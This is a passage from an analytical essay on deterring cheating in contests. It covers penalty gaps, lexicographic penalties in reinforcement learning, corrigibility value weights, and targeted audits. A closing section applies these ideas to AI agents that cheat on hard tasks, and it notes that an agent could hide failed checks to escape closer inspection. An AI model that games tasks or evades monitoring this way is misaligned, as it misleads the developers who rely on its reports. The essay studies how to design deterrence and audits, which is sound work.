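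Scores can be limited in the same way as money. If marks run from 0 to 1, with 1 for winning and 0 for a caught cheat, the only way to open a gap between losing honestly and being caught is to raise the mark for an honest loss. A gap of f requires a mark of f/(1 + f). The trailing agent's honest losses would have to earn 0.63 at 30% detection, 0.87 at 10%, and nearly 0.99 at 1%. A bounded scale can produce any finite gap, but when detection is rare, a win can earn barely more than an honest loss.

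### Punishing honest contestants by mistake

The gap also has to be larger if organisers sometimes punish honest contestants. With a false-positive rate of e, an honest contestant gets −f with probability e and otherwise wins with probability q, which gives an expected payoff of (1 − e)q − ef. This is at least as good as cheating when

(d − e)f ≥ (1 − d)c − (1 − e)q

How much a penalty deters cheating depends on the difference between d and e. If audits accuse honest contestants as often as they accuse cheats, a larger penalty hurts both equally and deters nobody. The table applies the condition to the trailing agent with q = 0.05, c = 0.8 and d = 0.3.

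| False-positive rate | Penalty gap needed | Honest contestant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.70 | 0.050 |
| 1% | 1.76 | 0.032 |
| 2% | 1.83 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 2.05 | −0.055 |
| 10% | 2.58 | −0.213 |

A false-positive rate of 2% raises the necessary gap only slightly, but it cuts the honest contestant's expected payoff by about three-quarters. At 5%, honesty is still no worse than cheating, but both are worse than a certain loss. If the contestant can stay out of the contest and get the losing payoff of 0, that is the best choice.

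Weaker contestants reach this point sooner. With e = 0.02 and an honest chance of 0.03, the gap needed is about 1.90, and an honest contestant then has an expected payoff of −0.009. At a gap of 1.87, cheating has an expected payoff of zero, so nobody gains by entering to cheat, and anyone whose honest chance is below about 3.8% does better to withdraw. A voluntary contest would never need a larger gap, because anyone not kept honest by a gap of 1.87 would leave. In a compulsory exam students cannot leave, and deterring one with no honest chance would take a gap of 2. That student would expect to lose 0.04 through wrongful punishment even while obeying the rules.

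Whether these withdrawals matter depends on the purpose of the contest. In *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, Thomas and Wang (2013) study contests that punish the worst performer, with no cheating involved. Contestants know their own ability and decide whether to enter. With five potential contestants and a punishment worth a tenth of the prize, only the most able 44% of the population would enter. If the punishment is as large as the prize, nobody enters. When the punishment is small, the least able contestants drop out, and those of middling ability try less hard because they face less competition from below. Only the most able try harder. A punishment can therefore be worthwhile if the organiser wants the best single performance, but it is often best not to punish if the organiser wants the most total effort.

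Wrongful punishment for cheating is a milder threat than a penalty for coming last, since it falls on a few honest contestants at random. But both tend to drive away people with little chance of winning, who may include the beginners a contest was meant to attract.

### Small violations and zero tolerance

A penalty large enough to deter serious cheating may be out of proportion to a minor violation. Applying it to both can also make serious cheating more attractive to someone who has already committed the minor violation. If both lead to expulsion, a student who has looked at a neighbour's paper faces no greater penalty for also using a crib sheet. Keeping the penalty for minor violations low leaves room to punish serious ones more severely.

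*Why Zero Tolerance of Misconduct Is Undesirable in Contests* (Gilpatric and Reiser, 2017) goes further in making the case for leniency. In their model, two equal contestants choose how much misconduct to commit, and the organiser chooses how much to tolerate. Zero tolerance does not always minimise total misconduct, because contestants who can commit a little without any risk of disqualification have less to gain by committing more.

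Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose each competitor has a 0.5 chance of winning when both are honest, serious cheating against an honest rival raises it to 0.8, and d = 0.3 with f = 0. Under zero tolerance, cheating against an honest rival is worth 0.56, more than the 0.5 from honesty. Now suppose the organiser permits some minor misconduct and both competitors use it. Their chances remain equal, but serious cheating now raises a competitor's chance only to 0.7, because the rival is already bending the rules. It is then worth 0.49, so both stay within the limit, though neither is completely honest. If serious cheating had offered only 0.7 to begin with, zero tolerance would have kept both completely honest, and permitting minor misconduct would have made matters worse. Gilpatric and Reiser find the same trade-off when the organiser does not know how strong the temptation is.

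Tolerance does little to stop an agent that is far behind from cheating. A trailing agent with a 0.05 chance of winning honestly would still cheat for a 0.49 chance. The argument for tolerance concerns where the limit should be, so it does not support light penalties for violations beyond that limit.

The later paper *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* (2023) narrows the case for tolerating misconduct. In its model, inspectors measure misconduct with some error, so the risk of disqualification rises gradually as misconduct increases, and a disqualified contestant receives the same prize as a loser. Tolerance is worthwhile when the misconduct produces something useful to the organiser. For example, aggressive sales tactics may bring in revenue even though they damage the brand. Tolerance also encourages effort, because contestants worry less about losing the prize through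 disqualification. If the misconduct produces nothing useful, zero tolerance can be best.

### Harsher penalties or kinder losses

The main advantage of a harsh penalty is that, if it works, organisers seldom have to impose it. If a $17,000 fine deters every cheat, they pay only for audits and appeals, although people they punish wrongly are still harmed. Consolation prizes have to be paid in every contest, even to losers who would never have cheated. In a contest with one winner and 99 losers, a consolation prize of $6,296 each would cost about $623,000. A fine also does not change the gap between prizes, so contestants have as much reason to work as before. It is usually the cheaper method when there are many losers, the audits rarely accuse honest people, and the contestants have money or a reputation they would hate to lose.

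Consolation prizes for losers work even on people who have none of these things, since the organisers are withholding their own money and have nothing to collect. They also do less harm when an audit is wrong. If the only punishment is leaving with nothing, an honest contestant punished by mistake is no worse off than if they had stayed at home, so no honest contestant has to withdraw for fear of a penalty. However, people with no hope of winning may enter for the consolation prize, and the organisers may have to limit entry. Consolation prizes are likely to be the cheaper method in small contests where detection is expensive and extra effort is not worth much.

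Organisers can also combine a fine with a consolation prize. If the winner's prize is $10,000, deterring the trailing agent takes a fine of $17,000, but a consolation prize of $3,000 reduces that to $8,900. If contestants can't pay even that, organisers can offer smaller prizes. *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* finds that when good performances are worth little compared with the cost of inspection, it may be best to run something like an amateur contest, with prizes so modest that no inspections are needed.

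## Lexicographic penalties, which rank any violation below any loss

A lexicographic penalty ranks outcomes first by violations, and by winning only when violations are equal. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. An agent can count all of its violations or only the detected ones.

| Outcome | Violations | Detected violations | Wins | Rank if detected violations come first | Rank if all violations come first |
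|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest win | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1st equal | 1st |
| Honest loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Cheated win | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1st equal | 3rd |
| Caught cheat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4th | 4th |

When results are uncertain, the agent compares the expected number of violations and uses the chance of winning only to break ties. If the trailing agent stays honest, it expects no violations. If it cheats at d = 0.3, it expects one violation, or 0.3 if only detected violations count. Either number is above zero, so the agent stays honest. Its 56% chance of winning by cheating doesn't affect the choice, and neither would a higher chance or a larger prize.

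### Counting violations or only detections

If an agent ranks a detected violation below any loss, any detection probability above zero deters it, so hiding the evidence helps only if it removes the risk completely. The agent will still use an undetectable cheat, because that adds no risk of a detected violation and raises its chance of winning from 5% to 80%. Wrongful punishment can also lead this agent to cheat. If audits wrongly flag 2% of honest agents, it will prefer any cheat that it can hide well enough to be flagged only 1% of the time.

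An agent that puts avoiding all violations first will refuse to cheat even when cheating can't be detected. Most designers would want such an agent, but a designer who sees only detected violations can't reward this priority directly. Suppose two agents face a series of contests in which cheating is undetectable. One never cheats and wins 5% of them, while the other always cheats and wins 80%. Both have clean records, so a designer who ranks agents by recorded violations and then by wins will choose the one that cheats.

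### Why no finite penalty does the same work

The penalty gap needed to deter the trailing agent rises from 1.7 at 30% detection to 14.2 at 5%, 74.2 at 1% and about 749 at 0.1%. When detection is rare, the gap needed is roughly (c − q)/d, here 0.75/d. This grows without limit as d approaches zero, so any finite penalty fails when detection is rare enough. Even a penalty worth 1,000 times the difference between winning and losing stops deterring this agent once organisers catch fewer than about one cheat in 1,300.

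Lexicographic penalties violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) states that under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Here A is an honest win, B an honest loss and C getting caught. With a penalty gap of f, the gamble that matches an honest loss has a winning chance of f/(1 + f), which is 63% when f = 1.7 and 98.7% when f = 74.2. The agent accepts any gamble with a higher winning chance. A lexicographic agent refuses the gamble at every winning chance below 100%, so for it no gamble is exactly as good as an honest loss.

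An infinite penalty is not a good substitute for a lexicographic one. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a patient but might also cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so under expected utility theory the doctor may give any of them. Smith instead scores each outcome with a list of numbers, with deaths first and lesser harms second. The doctor then has to choose the safest drug. Preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other standard axioms can be represented this way.

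A finite penalty is enough if the organisers know that detection never falls below some level. At 1% detection, a gap of 99 deters every agent, even one that has no chance of winning honestly and is sure to win if it isn't caught. A finite penalty is also enough if it applies to every violation, detected or not. Cheating can raise the chance of winning by at most 1, so a penalty slightly above 1 outweighs any possible gain. In a related construction, the 2026 paper *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* compresses the value an agent places on its own goals so that forbidden actions always score below the best permitted one.

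### Building the ordering into a learning system

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers usually combine everything they care about into one number, which makes any penalty finite. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) keeps the rewards separate. One of its algorithms could be applied to cheating as follows.

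1. The agent keeps two tables of estimates covering every action in every situation. The first estimates how well the action avoids future violations, and the second how much future success it brings.
2. When it has to act, the agent finds the best score in the first table and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance, τ.
3. It then looks up the surviving actions in the second table, discards those more than τ below the best, and picks at random from the rest. Now and then it skips both filters and tries a random action, but it does this less often as training goes on.
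4. After acting, it adjusts both estimates for that action, using the rewards it received and the value of the best action available next. In the second table, that next action must be one that survived the first filter, so the agent cannot count on future wins that depend on cheating.
5. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

Suppose the first table counts detected violations and τ is 0.1. At d = 0.3, cheating scores −0.3 and honesty scores 0, so the agent discards cheating before it consults the second table.

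Skalse and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the correct ordering if there are finitely many situations and actions, and the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The tolerance, τ, must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which designers generally cannot know in advance. For larger tolerances, the eventual shortfall on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound allows a shortfall as large as one whole violation.

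The agent also has to try cheating to learn about it, so the method does not keep it honest during training. *LexiSafe* (2026) avoids this by learning from existing data, again putting safety first and performance second. Action masking instead removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. This works from the start of training, but only against violations the designer can recognise in advance.

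A second family of algorithms from Skalse and colleagues maximises a weighted sum, as in training with an ordinary penalty, but adjusts the weights during training. If violations rise too far above the lowest level the agent has reached, the algorithm increases their weight. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty or decide beforehand how many violations are acceptable.

In one of their tests, the agent had to steer a car through a busy junction, and its first priority was to avoid collisions. None of the algorithms learned to collide noticeably less often than a car driven at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. The researchers count this as failing gracefully. The same behavior would be less desirable in a contest where detection is so rare that the agent can't learn any difference between cheating and honesty from its first-priority reward,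 because it would then do whatever helped it win.

### Five values in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses fixed weights to rank five values for an AI system. From highest to lowest priority, the system should defer to humans, preserve their access to its off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Each value has its own score, and the system maximises the weighted sum of the scores.

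Finite weights are enough here because the task reward is bounded and the other scores depend on what the system does, whether or not anyone catches it. For instance, truthfulness has a weight of 5 and scores +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie lowers the total by 10 points. If irreversible effects have a weight of 4 and a score between −1 and 0, and the task has a weight of 1 and a score between −1 and 1, a lie can gain at most 6 points on the other two. The system therefore tells the truth however badly its task is going.

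In practice, developers would have to train a model to produce these scores. If the model detected a lie only with probability d and scored undetected lies as true, the expected penalty for a lie would be 10d, which exceeds 6 only if d is above 60%. At 1% detection, the weight on truthfulness would have to be more than 300. The required penalty again grows as detection becomes less likely, because the system is now avoiding detected lies rather than all lies. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of failure when the scores are slightly wrong, but in the single-step case the limit depends on the largest error in any situation. If the model scores even one kind of lie as true, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning accurate scores.

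### An agent that refuses to act

The main objection to ranking any violation below any loss is that almost every action carries some risk of a violation. An athlete who eats in a restaurant might swallow a banned substance, and a student who writes an essay might reproduce a sentence they have forgotten reading. If avoiding violations always comes first, the athlete should skip the meal and the student should not write the essay. An agent that fears only detected violations has the same problem if audits ever produce false positives, so it will stay out of the contest if it can, even with a 95% chance of winning.

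In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) raise the problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier is guilty?

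Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three answers and finds fault with each. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, similar reasoning would stop courts from punishing anyone, because no verdict is certain. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer sets a threshold probability of innocence, below which the rescuer may weigh the risk against the lives at stake.

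The grid-world test by Skalse and colleagues may show this paralysis in practice. The agent was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and penalised for entering unsafe squares, and one move in ten went in a random direction. The safest algorithm was a lexicographic one that put safety first, and it never earned any reward. However, two other lexicographic algorithms earned more than all the remaining algorithms and were about as safe as most of them, so putting safety first does not always paralyse a learning system. These two may have avoided paralysis because their training only approximated a strict ordering.

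### Thresholds and rules about acts

Martin Smith's version of a threshold ignores any outcome whose probability is low enough, rescales the other probabilities and then applies the lexicographic ordering. This permits someone to drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny chance of a fatal crash. The idea of leaving such outcomes out of the decision comes from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018).

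Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%, and cheating has a 3% chance of being caught. If that chance is split evenly among 30 inspectors, each has a 0.1% chance of catching it, and an agent that treats them as separate outcomes ignores them all. Smith admits that thresholds could make the whole framework collapse, and proposes judging some risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

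Small risks also add up. An agent that ignores risks below 1% might take a 0.5% risk of a violation on each of 1,000 tasks, which makes at least one violation more than 99% likely. If the threshold covers all the tasks together, the agent can take that risk twice but must refuse it the third time. Jackson and Smith argue against thresholds on this basis, since two acts can each be permissible while doing both is forbidden.

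*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues that a threshold avoids the dilemma if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, since risks to different people then do not have to be added together. Huemer replies with a wartime example that poses a serious problem for a threshold based only on individual risk. If the threshold is 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may destroy a city chosen at random from ten, killing a million innocent people, because nobody's individual risk exceeds 10%.

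Thresholds can also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives one from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. In his simplest case, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. If keeping a promise outranks any pleasure, the principle rules out going to the game once the chance that they made the promise is at least 50%.

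This threshold would not excuse a student who knowingly uses a crib sheet, because the violation is certain even if detection is unlikely. But it would let a student who is behind risk doubtful acts, such as accepting help that has a 40% chance of breaking the rules. A well-prepared student has less reason to accept such help.

Tenenbaum would apply moral rules to kinds of intentional acts rather than to probabilities. A change in risk matters when it changes what kind of act someone is performing. For example, it may be wrong to endanger a bystander seriously in self-defence but permissible to expose them to a trivial risk. A rule against crib sheets then forbids using them however likely detection is. A student who accidentally repeats a forgotten sentence has not cheated, so students can write the essay despite that risk. I think this is the best answer to the paralysis objection for violations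 that are easy to define, but the boundaries between kinds of acts are vague, and trailing agents have the most to gain by testing them.

### How a tolerance brings the incentive back

If the agent tolerates some probability of detected violations, it again has nothing to lose by cheating when it is behind and detection is rare enough. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a detection probability d of 0.04, cheating is permitted, and the agent then prefers it to honesty by 0.77 to 0.05. The agent also has a reason to conceal its cheating again, because cutting d from 0.3 to 0.04 brings the violation within the tolerance. Making the penalty harsher has no effect, since the agent ignores violations within its tolerance.

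An allowance for violations over a whole series of contests creates a different problem, because the agent can save it for the contests where cheating helps most. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 contests, leads in 900 and trails in 100, with the same chances as before and d = 0.3, and may commit ten violations in total. Cheating where it leads would lower its chance of winning from 95% to 69%, so it cheats in ten of the contests where it trails and expects about five extra wins. Its violation rate is 1% overall, but 10% among the contests it was likely to lose.

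If the allowance covers ten *detected* violations instead, the agent can expect to cheat about 33 times before using it up. At 5% detection, the agent could expect to cheat about 200 times, enough for every contest in which it trails.

Huemer prefers to give each violation a large but finite weight and multiply it by its probability. This avoids both paralysis and sharp thresholds, but the penalty must again grow as detection becomes less likely. A designer who keeps the lexicographic ordering could instead vary the tolerance, which the general form of Skalse and colleagues' algorithm allows. Setting the tolerance close to zero when honest success is unlikely would remove most of the trailing agent's room to cheat, provided the designer can tell when the agent is trailing and detect violations often enough for the first reward to reflect them.

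## Checking trailing agents more closely

Organisers who check everyone equally must check often enough to deter whoever is hardest to deter. Most of those checks then go to people who would have stayed honest with far fewer. The third remedy moves checks from leaders to trailing agents, and the 2010 model by Stowe and Gilpatric shows how this works.

In the model, two players compete for a prize, and the higher output wins. One player starts ahead by a margin that both players and the organiser know. The lead may come from talent, effort, luck or an earlier round. Effort is already fixed, so each player decides only whether to cheat, as two salespeople might on the last day of a sales contest. Cheating adds a fixed amount to output, and chance adds or subtracts a random amount. An honest leader can therefore lose, and so can a trailing player who cheats. Stowe and Gilpatric vary the probability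 of an audit instead of the penalty, partly because experiments suggest that people respond more to the probability.

### Why the leader is sometimes the one to watch

Stowe and Gilpatric find that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are unlikely, and the trailing player has more when they are likely. This pattern comes from how each responds to the other. In the running example, a trailing agent that cheats alone cuts the leader's chance of winning from 95% to 20%.

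When audits are rare, each agent has to expect the other to cheat. If nobody is caught, a leader that also cheats raises its chance of winning from 20% to 95%, while a trailing agent that also cheats raises its chance only from 1% to 5%. When audits are frequent enough for each agent to expect the other to be honest, cheating can add 75 percentage points to the trailing agent's chance but only four to the leader's.

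Berentsen found a similar sequence by raising the fine instead of the audit rate. In the cases the paper solves fully, both athletes dope when the fine is low. As the fine rises, first only the favourite dopes, then each dopes some of the time, then only the underdog does, and finally neither does. In the middle range, a heavier fine makes the underdog dope *more* often, because the favourite is less willing to dope in response.

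So an organiser with few audits can't ignore the leader. Suppose the budget allows an average of 0.6 audits per contest, every audit of a cheat succeeds, and f = 0. The table shows how often each agent cheats in equilibrium.

| Leader's audit probability | Trailing agent's audit probability | Leader cheats | Trailing agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| 30% | 30% | 88% | 52% |
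| 10% | 50% | 91% | 18% |
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Moving most of the audits to the trailing agent reduces cheating overall, but moving all of them is the worst choice of the four. A leader that faces no audits always cheats. That leaves the trailing agent with almost no chance of winning honestly, so it cheats as well.

### Auditing both contestants or neither

Organisers can also reduce cheating without carrying out more audits by checking both contestants or neither (correlated audits), rather than deciding separately whether to check each one (independent audits). Stowe and Gilpatric show that correlated audits lead to less frequent cheating whenever the budget is too small to stop it entirely.

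Correlated audits remove one way a cheat can win. If both agents cheat and each has an independent 30% chance of being audited, there is a 21% chance that the organisers catch the leader and miss the trailing agent, which then wins by default. The leader has the same chance of winning by default. If the organisers always audit both agents together, neither cheat can win this way. An honest agent still wins whenever the organisers catch its opponent.

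In the running example, correlated audits cut the leader's cheating from 88% to 65% of contests. The trailing agent's cheating rises very slightly, from 52% to 53%, but the average number of cheats per contest falls from 1.40 to 1.19. In *Cheating in contests*, Gilpatric (2011) studied equally matched players who choose their effort as well as whether to cheat, and again correlated audits worked better, according to the summary in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*

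Correlating the checks doesn't make it easier to stop all cheating. An agent with an honest rival gains nothing from the rival's disqualification, so it doesn't matter to that agent whether the organisers check both at the same time.

### What targeting saves

Stowe and Gilpatric find that stopping all cheating costs less when the leader is audited with a lower probability than the trailing agent. The size of the saving can be calculated from each agent's detection threshold. The calculation below leaves out wins from a rival's disqualification, which can't occur while both agents are honest and audits make no mistakes. It also assumes that an audit always detects any cheating, so detection and audit probabilities are the same.

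| Penalty gap | Trailing agent's audit probability | Leader's audit probability | Audits per contest, targeted | Audits per contest, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.75% | 4.0% | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 2.0% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Targeting saves slightly less than half of the audits in every row because it removes nearly all of the leader's audits and none of the trailing agent's. It saves more when few people are trailing. Suppose 100 students take an exam, and cheating helps them as much as it helps the leader and the trailing agent. If 90 of them have a 95% chance of passing honestly and the other ten have a 5% chance, then with f = 0, equal treatment requires about 94 audits and targeting requires 13. If 90 of the students are trailing instead, targeting requires about 85.

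Targeting doesn't change the share of the trailing agent's cheating that organisers must catch to deter it. With f = 0, that share is still almost 94%, so if audits miss more than one cheat in 16, even auditing the agent every time won't deter it. A small penalty gap solves this problem. If audits find 90% of cheats and the organisers always audit the trailing agent, a gap of just over 0.03 is enough.

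Targeting also reduces the penalty that organisers need. If they average 0.6 audits per contest and split them equally between the two agents, they need a gap of 1.7 to deter both. If they instead audit the trailing agent 57% of the time and the leader just under 3%, a gap of about 0.51 is enough. Many more contestants could pay a fine of half the prize than one of 1.7 times the prize.

### Waiting to see who wins

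Curry and Mongrain (2009) target audits by result instead of by starting position. The working-paper version of *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* recommends monitoring the winner more than the loser. This can be combined with Stowe and Gilpatric's advice, because a trailing agent that cheats successfully becomes a winner. Stowe and Gilpatric suggest using both starting position and final rank.

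With f = 0, checking a loser deters nobody, because a losing cheat already has the worst payoff. The organisers can therefore wait for the result and then audit a winning trailing agent with probability 93.75% and a winning leader with probability 4%. If both agents are honest, the trailing agent wins only one contest in twenty, so the higher probability seldom applies. The organisers then need 0.085 audits per contest on average, compared with 0.98 when they choose whom to audit by starting position alone.

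The weakness of this approach is that failed attempts at cheating go unnoticed. At f = 1, this lets a losing cheat escape the penalty, so the audit probability for a winning trailing agent has to rise from 41.7% to 46.9%. The average is still only 0.04 audits per contest. Organisers may want to punish failed attempts anyway when the attempt is itself harmful, as when doping damages an athlete's health. They would also need to check some losers at random to find out how much cheating occurs.

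Checks on winners can only happen after the contest, and that timing may affect effort. Stowe and Gilpatric report that in Kräkel's model of doping, athletes put in more legal effort when the tests come before the contest.

Curry and Mongrain also recommend passing a disqualified winner's prize to the person who performed best without cheating. The running example already includes this rule. Without it, an honest contestant who finishes behind a cheat gets nothing even when the organisers catch the cheat. At 30% detection, the trailing agent would then do better by cheating whether or not the leader cheated. The leader's best response would be to cheat too, so both would always cheat.

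Passing a caught cheat's prize to an honest runner-up also helps when competitors are evenly matched. Suppose each has a 0.5 chance of winning when both are honest, and a sole cheat has a 0.8 chance if nobody notices. Without the rule, any detection probability between 37.5% and 60% allows two equilibria, one where both are honest and one where both cheat because neither wants to be the only honest competitor. With the rule, a detection probability just above 37.5%, rather than above 60%, is enough to make honesty the better choice whatever the rival does. O'Sullivan also has the cheat's fine paid to the clean rival.

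### Contests in which almost everyone is trailing

Targeting by starting position fails when there are so many contestants that nobody has a good chance of winning honestly. *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018) models a contest in which each player has a private level of ability and a fixed number of top performers win. Players can choose a manipulation that may raise or lower their result and that reduces their prize if they win. At first, weak players manipulate because they have nothing to lose, while strong players have little reason to. As more players enter, even strong players become less likely to win honestly, until everyone manipulates.

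The result assumes that a manipulator who wins still gets something, on average, after any punishment. A penalty that made a manipulated win worse than losing would violate this assumption. Lagziel and Lehrer accept that harsher penalties could help, but expect competitors to look for forms of manipulation that the rules punish only mildly.

Checking only winners takes few audits, even when there are many contestants. Suppose 100 equal contestants each have a 1% chance of winning, and being the only cheater would raise that chance to 10%. At f = 0, each contestant's detection threshold is 90%. Checking everyone at that rate takes 90 audits on average, while checking only the winner takes 0.9.

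### Finding out who is behind

Stowe and Gilpatric assume that the organiser knows the size of the lead. A chess federation has ratings and a school has earlier marks, but a company running an innovation contest may not know which team is behind. Trailing agents have an incentive to hide their position. With f = 0, a trailing agent that passes for a leader faces only a 4% chance of an audit, so it expects 0.77 from cheating. Earlier cheating can also hide a weak position, since a student who has copied since the first test will look strong.

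In repeated contests, checking trailing agents more closely can partly restore deterrence. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers an organiser who gives one resource in each round, such as computing time within a firm, to whoever reports the greatest need. The organiser can audit the winner and permanently excludes anyone found to have exaggerated. Auditing everyone at the same rate is wasteful, because exclusion deters people less when they expect to gain little in later rounds.

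Their solution sets the audit probability to one divided by the agent's expected future gain, up to a maximum of 100%. If a single win is worth at most 1 and an agent expects to gain 0.1 per round, the organiser audits 1% of its wins with 1,000 rounds left, 10% with 100 rounds left and all of them in the last ten rounds. If an agent expects to gain only 0.001 per round, the organiser audits every win from the start. As long as almost everyone is honest, the total number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

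The organiser doesn't know these expected gains, so it estimates them from how often each agent wins. Until it has an estimate for an agent, it audits all of that agent's wins, which makes it hard to build a false record. Agents can still try to distort the estimates, so Dai and colleagues let any agent flag an estimate as biased. If an estimate is too high, the organiser will audit that agent too rarely, which gives its rivals a reason to object, while the agent itself has a reason to object to an estimate that is too low. This relies on the assumption that the agents know each other's prospects even though the organiser doesn't, so it would work less well among strangers.

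Organisers who can't tell which agents are trailing can look for suspicious conduct instead. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) experimentally compared random inspections of firms with inspections that became more likely the more a firm appeared to under-report. The targeted inspections made reporting more honest but also lowered output.

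### Leaders who cheat anyway

Closer checks on trailing agents could also be aimed at the wrong people. In a working paper on doping without regulation, Müller finds that in the main case only strong athletes dope, and that extra competition encourages them further while discouraging weak ones. This fits Stowe and Gilpatric's result for low audit rates and is a good reason to check leaders too.

When audits are frequent enough to stop the trailing agent from cheating, the leader has much less reason to cheat, provided it believes the audits will work. At f = 1, a 2% chance of an audit deters a leader that is sure its rival will be honest. If the leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the trailing agent will cheat regardless, deterring it takes 4%. Even a leader certain that its rival will cheat would be deterred at about 22%. Auditing the leader that often would bring the total to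 0.64 audits per contest, still below the 0.83 that equal treatment requires, so organisers can allow for the leader's doubts about its rival and still save money.

### Honest outsiders

Extra checks expose weaker contestants to more false accusations. Suppose 2% of audits of honest contestants wrongly find cheating. At f = 1 with targeting by starting position, an honest trailing agent is about 20 times as likely as an honest leader to be wrongly punished. Its expected payoff falls from 0.05 to 0.041, while the leader's falls only from 0.95 to 0.949.

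Waiting for the result before auditing removes most of this burden, since honest trailing agents rarely win and so are rarely audited. The trailing agent's expected payoff is then 0.049. Berentsen similarly proposes fining winners who test positive but only disqualifying losers who do, to avoid driving away honest weak athletes with a uniform fine.

With 30% detection and 2% false positives, deterring the trailing agent this way takes a fine of 2.14 instead of 1.83, but it raises the agent's payoff from staying honest from 0.013 to 0.047. The fine mainly affects cheats because an honest trailing agent wins 5% of the time and an undetected cheat wins 80%. Berentsen also shows that this method can need fewer tests than a uniform fine, sometimes even when the winner's fine is already at its maximum.

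Neither approach does much to protect an honest outsider who wins. With f = 0 and audits of 93.75% of such winners, that person has a 1.9% chance of losing a deserved victory, against less than 0.1% for a winning favourite. Requiring a second, independent test before disqualification would reduce both risks. Korakitis and Tzamos, in *Strategic Testing in Games*, instead start with the rate of accusations that organisers will tolerate. They then look for the rule that limits how far a player's accepted winnings can exceed what an honest player would expect, so that any cheats who go undetected gain little.

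### When an AI agent is trailing

An AI agent working on a task often has no rival, so trailing means being unlikely to complete the task honestly. One sign is that the task is hard, which developers can judge by how rarely similar systems complete it. Other signs appear during the work, such as the agent repeatedly failing the same check or having used most of its time.

Suppose an agent attempts 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Working honestly, it has a 95% chance of completing each easy task and a 5% chance of completing each hard one. Cheating would raise these chances to 99% and 80%, but developers score a detected cheat as a failure. An honest agent would report about 855 successes on the easy tasks and five on the hard ones. Auditing about 4% of the easy successes and 93.75% of the hard ones would remove the gain from cheating on either kind of task, and would take about 39 audits.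 Auditing 93.75% of all reported successes would take about 806. If the agent reported 80 successes on the hard tasks instead of five, that number alone would give developers reason to suspect cheating.

Signs that appear during the work are easier to manipulate than the difficulty of the task. An agent that learned that failed checks lead to closer inspection could run fewer checks or hide the results. Developers can avoid this by rating each task's difficulty before the agent starts, but the ratings depend on past records, and a task will look easy if earlier systems cheated on it without being noticed. A rating also can't show that a normally easy task has become impossible because someone forgot to supply a file, so developers still need to watch for repeated failures.

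## How people who are losing behave in experiments, sport and business

The deterrence formula predicts that people will cheat more as their chance of winning honestly falls, and less once getting caught is clearly worse than losing. Researchers have tested both predictions on people, though rarely in the same study.

### Why losing and cheating might go together

A competitor who is losing may cheat because being caught would leave them no worse off than losing. Losing can also change how someone feels about risk. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people judge an outcome against a reference point, such as a goal, and those who have fallen short of it accept gambles they would refuse if they were ahead. Dishonest people may also end up in weak positions more often. A student who has copied for years, for example, may never have learned the material.

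These explanations call for different remedies. A larger penalty gap should deter someone who has nothing to lose, but may do less to deter someone desperate to make up for a loss. If dishonest people tend to end up in weak positions, organisers would do better to screen entrants. Records of who cheated are seldom enough to separate the three explanations, because the same person is often behind, upset about it and not very honest. Experiments can separate them by putting people in a weak position at random or measuring their honesty beforehand.

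### Weak performers in a contest

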